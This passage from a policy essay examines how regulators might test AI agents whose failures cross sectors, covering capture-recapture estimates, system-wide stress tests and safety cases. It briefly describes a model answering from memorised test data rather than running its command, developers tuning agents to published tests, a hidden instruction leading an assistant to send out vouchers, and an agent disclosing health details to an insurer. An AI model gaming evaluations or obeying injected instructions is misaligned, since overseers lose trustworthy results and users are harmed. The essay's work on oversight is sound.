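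Air Canada's chatbot might well have failed a baseline test for false answers. Sector modules probably wouldn't have caught the Medicare or Hugging Face break-ins, although a task with a blocked login might have caught the Medicare one. Three hand-picked cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and nobody can replay incidents against a complete test stack until a country has one.

Hindsight is a problem even with a larger sample. Someone who already knows that a chatbot invented a refund policy will easily believe that a test for false answers would have caught it. Reading a scenario was a poor guide to what Luong and Sanyal's runs exposed, so testers should rebuild at least some of the incidents and run them. They should also use incidents that happened after the modules were written, because the modules may have been designed to catch the earlier ones.

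Public incident databases have gaps too, because an incident enters one only if somebody notices it, connects it to an AI system and makes it public. Dramatic failures and well-known companies will therefore tend to be overrepresented, while small losses spread over many people, such as slightly higher insurance premiums, will be missing. The databases also don't record how often agents did the same tasks safely, so 50 incidents with shopping agents and five with benefits agents wouldn't show which kind of agent is more dangerous.

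These biases matter most for cross-sector failures, because the victim often sees only the last step. Replay can prove that a stack misses a particular kind of failure, but it can't show what share of all failures the stack misses.

### Counting what two teams both miss

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later counting how many of a second catch have marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for estimating the number of failures in an AI agent.

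Suppose one team finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all failures, its list of 30 implies a total of 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so about 42 remain unseen. A version of the estimate that corrects for small counts adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end, which gives (41 × 31 ÷ 13) − 1, or about 97 failures in total.

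The estimate depends heavily on how many failures the teams find in common. With eight in common instead of 12, it would be 150, and with 16 it would be 75. Using more teams makes the estimate more stable, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for software inspections at four inspectors.

The formula allows one team to be better than the other. But it makes two assumptions that don't hold for sector modules: that one team finding a failure doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it, and that all failures are about equally easy to find.

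Suppose an agent has 50 failures in health tasks and 50 in finance tasks. A health module finds 40 of the first group and a finance module finds 30 of the second, so together they miss 30. No failure appears on both lists, because the modules were built to find different things. The simple formula therefore divides by zero, and the corrected one gives an estimate of (41 × 31 ÷ 1) − 1 = 1,270 failures in total.

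*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a real case of this. An earlier study had searched mathematical writing for citations by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, which implied that the search had covered 27% to 35% of the links. But an author needs to cite a result only one way, so the two lists overlapped less than they would by chance, and this inflated the estimated total number of links.

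Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a software security company, compared an AI reviewer with the company's own code scanner. With one setting of Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewer matched all of the scanner's findings for ten of 17 types of flaw, including SQL injection, and none for four others. Two such reviewers would agree on nearly everything they found, so the formula would give a low estimate of the flaws remaining, even though both would have missed the scanner's findings for those four types.

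Cross-sector failures are an extreme case. Suppose the agent in the first example also has 50 failures that appear only when a task crosses from one sector to another, and neither team runs such a task. The teams still find 40 and 30 failures, with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 100, although the true total is now 150.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts models by whether they let bugs differ in difficulty and testers differ in skill. The more elaborate models help only to a limited extent, because they still have to assume something about the failures nobody found, and the data can't confirm that assumption.

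### Why modules should overlap on purpose

Regulators can still use capture-recapture if they give two teams the same target. A health regulator and a financial regulator could each write tests for a hospital booking followed by an insurance renewal, without seeing the other's work. The overlap between their findings would give a reasonable estimate of how many failures both missed in that sequence, though not in any other.

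Overlap is useful even if nobody does this calculation. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends overlap because every test makes assumptions about how a model will approach the task. A capable model may fail one test for an odd reason and a weak model may pass by luck, so a second test of the same ability serves as a check. The Korean and Singaporean institutes found a large difference in results when they ran the same tasks in two setups.

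Companies will reasonably object if three regulators require three nearly identical tests. But the overlap can be small, and it should cover the places where a single regulator is most likely to miss something, usually the hand-offs.

The teams should also work in different ways. Theodoro (2026) shows why in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which uses capture-recapture to estimate the number of actions missing from every log. In joint tests, too, testers who rely on logs can't see a leak that the logs didn't record.

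Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly cutting off the software that delivered two activity logs. A third record showed the final state of the system, such as which files and orders existed at the end. It missed anything the agent had later undone. The estimate of the missing actions is

(actions only in the final state × actions only in the activity logs) ÷ actions in both

With numbers close to the experiment's averages, a run of 330 actions might have 33 that appear only in the final state, 110 only in the activity logs and 165 in both. The estimated number of missing actions is 33 × 110 ÷ 165 = 22, which matches the true number, 330 − (33 + 110 + 165) = 22.

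The method's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly around times the laptop went to sleep or ran low on battery. Counting all of those as misses would lower the success rate to just under the 90% target set in advance. This is good evidence that the method can work for AI agents, although it comes from one experimental setup.

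Without the final-state record, the interval contained the true number in only ten of the 277 runs. The same outages had affected both activity logs, so their agreement was little evidence of what both had lost. Two teams that use the same scenarios and the same AI judge could have the same problem.

A wrong estimate can also look precise. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs miss a fifth more of the actions that weren't visible in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time but was barely wider than before. Regulators would have to check how the teams worked, because the result alone wouldn't reveal the error.

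### What rare findings reveal

A single team can make a different kind of estimate from the types of failure it saw only once. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) explains that things seen once or twice were nearly missed, so many similar things probably were missed. The simplest method, Good-Turing estimation, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

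If testers sort 1,000 real requests to an agent into types of situation and 30 types occur only once, about 3% of future requests will probably involve a type that isn't in the sample. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this estimate to machine-learning systems in use, and also covers situations with some examples but too few to rely on.

This estimates how often people will do something untested, not how often the agent will fail. The estimate also depends on how finely testers sort the requests. If they treat every insurance renewal as the same situation, a renewal after a hospital booking won't count as new.

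### A stress test for a whole system

Financial regulators have already faced firms that look safe separately but cause harm together. Many British pension schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which hold UK government bonds (gilts) to match the pensions the schemes owe. Some of these funds borrow to increase their holdings. When gilt prices fell sharply in September 2022, the funds needed cash or collateral and sold gilts to raise it. The sales pushed prices down further and forced more sales, until the Bank of England started buying gilts.

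Each fund had a sensible reason to sell. The danger came from many funds doing it at once in a market that couldn't absorb the sales.

In June 2023 the Bank of England launched its first system-wide exploratory scenario. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial trades (Bank of England, 2024). The Bank worked with the FCA, the Pensions Regulator and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers.

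The Bank gave the firms a hypothetical two-week crisis in which gilt prices fell, companies' borrowing costs rose and a hedge fund collapsed. In the first round, the firms worked out their losses and described how they would respond. The Bank combined the answers, scaled them up to represent the whole market, and looked for conflicts between what firms expected of one another. In the second round, it made parts of the crisis worse to reflect those answers and asked the firms whether they would change their plans.

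| Within one sector | With the sectors together |
|---|---|
| Investment funds and other non-banks expect to borrow more cash against their gilts | Banks would generally refuse to lend more at the start of the crisis |
| LDI funds rebuild their safety buffers by asking pension schemes for money | Some schemes raise it by selling company bonds, which adds to the pressure on that market |
| Firms sell assets to reduce their own risk | Sales of company bonds come too fast for buyers to absorb, and the market seizes up |

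The second row is especially relevant to sector modules. After 2022, regulators pushed LDI funds to hold larger buffers, which partly explains why the gilt market held up better in the exercise. But rebuilding those buffers moved some of the selling into company bonds. A test of LDI funds alone could have shown the improvement without showing this shift.

The Bank concluded that sector-specific analysis alone would not have revealed such interactions. Although the Bank was assessing its own exercise, the disagreement over lending is strong evidence because the Bank found it by comparing the two sides' answers. Traditional stress tests usually examine one sector, and computer models of the whole system are poor at predicting how firms will behave under pressure.

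The results are less useful as a forecast because the firms reported what they thought they would do, large firms were overrepresented, and the exercise started from the firms' finances on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were lending more cash against gilts than they borrowed at that date, but they became large net borrowers during 2024.

The second exercise covers private markets, where investors buy companies or lend to them outside public exchanges. It began in December 2025, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*. In June 2026 the Bank sent the 46 participants a scenario with a five-year global recession in which the UK economy shrinks by 4%. In *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), the Bank promised interim findings later in 2026 and a final report in 2027.

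Regulators could run a similar exercise with AI agents from a bank, an insurer and a clinic. The participants could connect their agents to copies of one another's systems and observe how the agents respond, rather than having to guess. In the first round, each agent might face the same fault in a shared model. In the second, each would also face the effects of the other agents' actions.

The need for such tests is growing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and the dynamics among them. But the test results could go out of date even faster than the hedge funds' finances, since a single update can change how an agent behaves.

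### Letting an AI system search

All these methods start with something people have chosen, such as a fault, an incident or a crisis. In open-ended automated auditing, an AI model invents situations itself, tests the agent in them, reads the results and follows up anything suspicious. The model might find the heart scan problem even if no one had thought of it.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ways to judge such a search. The system creates new attack prompts during the run, within a fixed budget. The measures include how many distinct failures it confirms in a given time, how many turn out to be false alarms, whether the failures recur, and how much they differ from known attacks. Novelty matters most for finding gaps, because a search that rediscovers published attacks adds little to a stack.

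Another measure counts how many of six threat categories the search reaches. It helps spot a search that gets stuck on one kind of attack but, like a coverage matrix, doesn't show whether any test crossed from one sector to another.

Related work suggests that automated searches have large blind spots. Snyk's AI reviewer missed some types of flaw and could flag harmless code that looked vulnerable. The models that wrote Luong and Sanyal's test suites all missed some of the same legal requirements. A list of possible hand-offs between sectors would help an automated auditor avoid similar omissions.

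A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence that an agent is safe when the failure is rare. Suppose one agent never leaks health data and another leaks it in 1% of runs. The first is about 20 times as likely as the second to complete 300 runs without a leak. But if the second leaks only once in 100,000 runs, both are almost equally likely to complete 300 runs without a leak, so the test barely helps to tell them apart.

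Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out this kind of limit and compared eight test suites with it. The suites were large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. An automated auditor can do better if it makes the rare failure much more likely to appear in an unsafe agent than in a safe one. Kaur argues that this difference matters more than the number of successful attacks, because an auditor that can make every agent fail doesn't help decide which one to approve.

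### The cost of looking

Seeding faults takes fairly little work. Suppose testers run each of 20 faulty agents through the 12 cross-sector tests, with 29 runs per test to catch a failure that occurs one time in ten. Including the unbroken agent brings the total to 7,308 runs, which computers can do in parallel. Human review would probably take longer. If one person reviewed a tenth of the runs for ten minutes each, the work would take about three weeks.

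Whole-system exercises take much more time and work than seeding faults. The Bank's first one took 17 months from launch to final report, and Lyon (2026) reports in *Private credit firms draft in City advisers* that firms in the second may bring in outside advisers. It would make sense to seed faults whenever an agent changes substantially, and to save whole-system exercises for markets where many agents interact.

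Gekker and colleagues advise test designers to estimate how long a suite will stay relevant and plan for its maintenance. For a stack, that means updating the copies of hospital and insurance systems as well as the scenarios.

### When developers know the tests

Developers can tune their agents to a published stack of tests, and some of the tests may end up in a model's training data by accident. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to find hidden text in a file. It wrote a command to open the file and then, without running the command, wrote the file's correct contents, evidently because the exercise was in its training data.

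An agent tuned in this way could pass all 12 cross-sector tests and still mishandle a slightly different hand-off. Tuning would also distort the estimates, because if developers know which faults testers usually plant, the stack will seem to catch more faults than it does in practice.

Regulators can reduce the danger by publishing what an agent must do while keeping some scenarios private. Developers would know, for example, that an agent must not volunteer health details without approval, but not which forms the testers will use. Changing names and amounts may not be enough, because models can often recognise the underlying pattern.

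Withholding tests is easy to get wrong. Luong and Sanyal's software was supposed to withhold some requirements when the language models wrote their tests. A later check of the code showed that the software had withheld none in three of the five combinations of industry and country, and only one or two per suite in the others.

A regulator can look for tuning by comparing an agent's results on published and private tests. If the agent passes 99% of the published tests and 80% of the private ones, it may have been tuned to the published tests, or the private tests may just be harder. Running both sets on an older agent, built before the tests were published, would help to tell which. If the older agent passes 80% of each, the new agent has probably learned the published tests without becoming any safer on the rest.

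## Who should be responsible for the risks left over?

Somebody also has to write the private tests, keep the copies of hospital and insurance systems up to date, and decide what happens to an agent that fails. Sector regulators can do this for their own sectors. For the risks that no module covers, a country could rely on a forum of regulators, a lead regulator for each product, an authority for all sectors, duties on developers, or a sandbox that several sectors share.

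The table gives a rough judgement of how far each arrangement would close the five kinds of gap if it worked as intended.

| Arrangement | Harms outside every remit | Harms at a hand-off | Harms only in the aggregate | Harms left to another regulator | Harms that the law covers but no test exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum of regulators | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Lead regulator for each product | No | Mostly | No | Mostly | Partly |
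| Authority for all sectors | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Duties on the developer | Partly | Mostly | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Cross-sector sandbox | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

### What sector regulators do best

Any of these arrangements should leave most of the testing to sector regulators. A health regulator knows when a delayed scan is dangerous, and a financial regulator knows when a loan is unsuitable. They also have legal powers, such as the FCA's power to stop a firm from lending. Until Parliament passed a law giving a new body similar powers, it could only publish its findings.

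Extra tests also cost money. If three regulators each order the 12 cross-sector tests, with 300 runs per test, the company has to do 10,800 runs instead of 3,600. If a person reviews a tenth of the runs for ten minutes each, the reviews take 180 hours instead of 60. Meta could afford that easily, but a startup might drop the product. Building three separate copies of the hospital's and insurer's systems would probably cost even more.

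A little deliberate overlap is still worth paying for, but three full sets are not.

### A forum of regulators

The UK already has a forum, the DRCF. It is a voluntary body with about 20 full-time staff, and its four members fund it equally, according to Rijo. It can't make rules, take enforcement decisions or direct its members. It publishes joint positions, and it ran a pilot service that gave companies free, informal advice on all four regulators' rules at once.

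A forum costs little and leaves decisions with the experts. The law firm Ashurst points to the members' shared horizon scanning and joint scenario analysis. Members can also agree on terms. UK Finance, a trade body, complained in its *Response to call for views* (2025) that the lack of a consistent definition of agentic AI made it difficult to classify risks and discuss them with regulators. The DRCF's March paper has since described five levels of autonomy, from "tool" to "autonomous actor". The four regulators could use such a scale to decide which agents need joint tests.

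Muse's UK launch on 24 November was a chance to run one. Eight days earlier, the regulators had written jointly to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the AI minister. According to the DRCF (2026), the letter described their coordinated work and what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. In a passage Loosemore quotes, the regulators said some firms had approached them early and constructively, but complained that others had not.

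Each regulator then dealt with Meta in its own way. The CMA obtained changes to the terms and conditions. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says Meta has committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, so that the ICO can scrutinise the technology as it develops. The FCA asked to test Muse jointly with Meta before the launch, but Meta declined.

Stenlund (2026), in *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*, reports that Meta refused to let the FCA test its AI agent, Muse, citing Wired and the FCA's head of innovation, Colin Payne. The FCA had offered its own test environment to see how Muse would deal with ordinary consumers, and was especially interested in payments and in users who might not understand the consequences of their instructions. Payne said such tests normally take weeks or months to prepare, but Meta had told the FCA of its plans only in October. Meta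 says it has had a constructive dialogue with the regulators and will continue to cooperate.

Three of the regulators could have used the same simulated purchase. Instead, the CMA and the ICO published joint tips for users, including checking whether a permission is for a single task or ongoing. The advice is good, but it leaves customers to watch for a problem that could be tested for before launch.

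In December 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended giving the forum a legal basis, an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between its members. The government refused in March 2022, arguing that a body able to direct regulators could make their independence and accountability less clear. This is a reasonable concern, because if such a body overruled the FCA and customers lost money, Parliament would have trouble deciding whom to blame.

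A narrower power would avoid much of the problem. The board could decide which member must write a missing test, and by when, without telling any regulator how to interpret the law. That would deal with most of the harms that regulators leave to one another, and help with hand-offs and market-wide harms that fall within the members' remits.

It wouldn't help if none of the members had the power to act. *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Star in March, described such a case. The FCA couldn't take action against Meta over illegal financial advertisements, because Ofcom regulates Meta. Ofcom couldn't act on paid scam advertisements either, because the government had delayed the relevant part of the Online Safety Act until at least 2027. Even if the two regulators had agreed about everything, neither could have fined Meta for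 those advertisements.

### A lead regulator for each product

A lead regulator would be responsible for a whole product, including the parts outside its own field, and could call on other regulators for help. The retailer with the shopping assistant would deal with one authority, which couldn't assume that someone else was testing whether a hidden instruction makes the assistant send out vouchers. That authority could also order a test of a complete purchase, from the privacy notice to the delivery.

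The American insurer AIG is a warning against relying on formal responsibility. US states supervised its insurance businesses, while the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks, supervised the group as a whole because AIG owned a savings bank. But the danger was in a unit called AIG Financial Products, which had sold huge amounts of credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a debt goes bad, many of them on debts backed by US mortgages. As these debts lost value, the buyers could demand cash as security. In September 2008 AIG ran out of money to pay them, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

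*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission that Congress set up, explains how the OTS missed this. The OTS was in charge of the whole group but mostly looked after the savings bank, the part it understood. One of its officials told the commission that its authority over the group was meant to protect the bank, and that it was not supposed to focus on what a unit like AIG Financial Products could do to AIG. A former OTS director said that even in September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on the swaps.

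Supporters of lead regulators can reply that AIG had the wrong one, because its savings bank, a minor part of the business, determined who supervised the group. Governments could instead choose a product's lead regulator based on where the product could do the most damage, and review the choice whenever it gained new functions.

This should work for a product with a clear main use, such as a robot for care homes. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent. If most of the woman's requests involve shopping, the CMA might become her agent's lead regulator, and its staff would have to spot a problem between a hospital and an insurer. A rule based on the greatest possible damage might instead make the health regulator the lead, but it knows little about insurance forms.

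Even a good lead regulator would look at one product at a time. AIG's failure was so dangerous partly because many banks relied on its swaps. Nobody could see that reliance by examining AIG alone. Similarly, three lead regulators could each approve a different lender's pricing agent without running the three agents together.

### An authority for all sectors

The EU's AI Act covers every sector, but several bodies share its enforcement. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) describe each body's role in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities monitor most other AI systems, and an AI Board of member states' representatives coordinates them. Many of the national authorities will probably be existing sector regulators, so much of the enforcement would still be divided by sector.

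Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers are most useful when firms in several sectors depend on one model, because the AI Office can deal directly with the company that made it.

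The usual objection is that rules that cover all sectors fit individual sectors badly. A doctor can use an explanation of why software flagged a possible tumour, but a self-driving car has to brake before anyone could read one. An accuracy requirement of 95% might be needlessly strict for software that sorts emails and far too lax for software that calculates insulin doses. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, and Deckenbrunnen and colleagues note that the Commission had not yet approved the sector standards that companies need in practice.

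A central authority could address this by leaving the pass marks to sector regulators and taking responsibility only for shared models and hand-offs. But the AI Office's current role doesn't fit that job very well. The heart scan problem comes from an agent's memory and permissions, which are part of the product built around the model. Under Article 75 of the Act, the AI Office can supervise the product as well as the model if the same company developed both. But if a startup builds an insurance agent on another company's model, the product remains mainly the responsibility of national authorities.

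The AI Office also has different priorities. The EU's code of practice requires providers to assess four risks, and a slightly higher insurance premium isn't one of them. So an authority can cover all sectors and still have no test for an ordinary harm that falls between two of them.

Some campaigners want a broader authority in the UK. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) asks the prime minister for an AI bill that places duties on companies throughout a system's life and creates an independent oversight body with enough power and resources to hold those companies to account. The signatories also complain that the government missed a November deadline to respond to a parliamentary committee's report on AI and human rights.

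Such a body could examine agents that fill in benefits forms. But its mandate would centre on human rights, so there would probably still be nobody responsible for the shopping assistant's extra van journeys. It would also start with little expertise in any sector, and it might compete with the FCA and the ICO to hire people who know how to test AI agents.

### Making the developer prove it

A regulator that writes test modules can fill only the gaps it notices. A safety case makes the company responsible for finding them, because the company must argue, with evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. The UK introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. A hand-off between shifts contributed to the disaster, because the night shift started a pump without knowing that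 the day shift had removed its safety valve.

A safety case for the woman's agent might claim that the agent never volunteers health details to an insurer without her approval. The company could support this with three pieces of evidence:

- The agent's memory records where each fact came from.
- Its access to the health record ends when the booking is complete.
- It made no such disclosure in 300 runs of a booking followed by a renewal.

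If the company had tested the booking and the renewal only separately, its safety case would lack the third piece. The agent would still pass a set of single-sector test modules, but a regulator should reject the safety case because the company wouldn't have supported its claim.

Safety cases are the best of the five arrangements for harms that the law covers but no test checks for. The company controls the agent's memory and permissions, knows which tasks people give it, and can run the tests before launch. If the law makes the company answer for the whole product, it also can't leave a risk to somebody else as easily as a regulator can.

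The main danger is that a safety case becomes mere paperwork. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had made many errors and missed the danger, largely because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An outside company acting as independent adviser also failed to catch the mistakes.

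Outside audits therefore help only if auditors test the argument themselves. A regulator could check an auditor by supplying an agent with a deliberately planted cross-sector fault, such as continued access to the health record during the renewal. An auditor who approves that agent has probably read documents instead of running it.

American policy is moving towards such audits. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says it is the first state law to do so. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.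 Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they have those standards to audit against.

Even with these measures, moderate cross-sector harms could still be nobody's responsibility. California's SB 53, an earlier law of the same kind, defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose careless AI agents add $40 a year to the insurance premiums of two million people. That costs customers $80 million a year, spread over two million separate incidents, and injures nobody. An auditor who used California's definition would have no reason to look for this harm.

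There are good reasons to define the risk narrowly. Audits are expensive, a catastrophe is much harder to reverse than a high premium, and consumer law already partly protects people from smaller losses. But that protection often depends on a customer complaining, and the woman doesn't know her agent mentioned the scan.

A modest extension might be enough. Developers could list the regulated sectors in which their agent can act, state which pairs they have tested together, and have the auditor check a sample. For an agent that works in four sectors, the list would have 12 entries. Smaller companies that build agents on other firms' models would need the same duty, because laws aimed at large frontier developers usually won't cover them.

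Duties on developers work much less well for harms that appear only in the aggregate. A company that sells pricing agents can't prove how they will behave against rivals' agents it has never seen. It can release new functions gradually and watch what happens, an approach firms discussed with the DRCF, but it will see only its own customers' data.

### A cross-sector sandbox

A sandbox could bring the company, the hospital, the insurer and their regulators together to test one agent. They could all watch the same booking and renewal, and a regulator who thought the result was fine could hear immediately why another disagreed. The UK government's proposed AI Growth Lab comes closest to this. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a sandbox for the whole economy that would make targeted changes to rules, with safeguards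 and careful monitoring.

The power to change rules could make companies more willing to reveal failures that cross sectors. A company has little reason to reveal such a failure to five regulators if one of them can then fine it. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that companies in the EU fear that a sandbox under the AI Act won't protect them from penalties under other laws, such as the rules for medical devices.

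The UK government proposed two designs for the AI Growth Lab, according to RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*. The government could run one central Lab for all sectors, or regulators could lead separate Labs for particular sectors or for uses that cut across them. Separate Labs would make better use of sector expertise but could reproduce the gaps between modules. A central Lab is the safer choice for finding cross-sector failures, unless regulators commit to running at least one Lab together.

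Only part of the Lab exists. The call for evidence closed in January 2026. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords in March that the responses would inform forthcoming legislation, and a peer replied that a single AI bill for all sectors would be clearer than a series of separate ones. On 5 June another minister, Kanishka Narayan, still described what the Lab "would" do, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

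Four days later the government launched an advisory version, starting with a pilot in legal services, according to the consultancy website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The site gave autumn 2026 as an approximate, unconfirmed date for introducing the law that would give the Lab its powers. Officials may learn how to run a sandbox from a pilot in one sector, but they will learn little about hand-offs between sectors.

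The British and Irish Law, Education and Technology Association (BILETA) supports the Lab, but its consultation response also warns of significant legal and operational hurdles. One concern is that the Online Safety Act discourages AI developers. This concern reflects the Lab's main purpose of helping products that current rules hold back.

That purpose is a bigger obstacle to finding unowned risks than the slow legislation. No rule stops the woman's agent from booking appointments and renewing insurance, so its developer has no reason to apply. The products most likely to enter already have a problem with a regulator, so their risks are less likely to be unowned.

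Voluntary entry makes this worse. Meta turned down the FCA's test even though Muse had gained more than ten million users in North America in about two months. The UK could require the largest agents to take joint tests before they handle payments or health records, and leave entry voluntary for everyone else. Developers would object to the delay, with some justification, since a test that takes three months to prepare could keep a useful product from millions of people. Regulators could shorten the wait by building the copies of the hospital's and insurer's systems in advance.

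With such a requirement, a sandbox would be a good place to find harms at hand-offs. It could also catch some market-wide harms if several companies' agents took part at once. But testing there would be temporary, and somebody would still have to act on the results after the product left the sandbox.

### Giving each gap an owner

In a workable combination, the developer would first have to show that its agent handles the 12 kinds of hand-off safely. A lead regulator would check that evidence and could order more tests in a shared sandbox. If the regulators couldn't agree on a lead within, say, 30 days, the DRCF's board would choose one. The board would need a narrow legal power to do this, which it currently lacks.

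A different body should be responsible for harms that appear only in the aggregate, because neither a developer nor a product's lead regulator can see the whole market. The CMA could run the tests of competing pricing agents, and the FCA could host them when the agents belong to lenders. Somebody would also have to keep the register of which firms use which models. In the UK this might be DSIT, since the register needs to include both hospitals and banks.

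Ministers and Parliament should be responsible for harms outside every regulator's remit, because regulators can't extend their own powers. They may reasonably decide that the shopping assistant's van journeys belong in transport policy and need no AI test. If they published such decisions next to the ownership matrix, testers could tell deliberate gaps from oversights.
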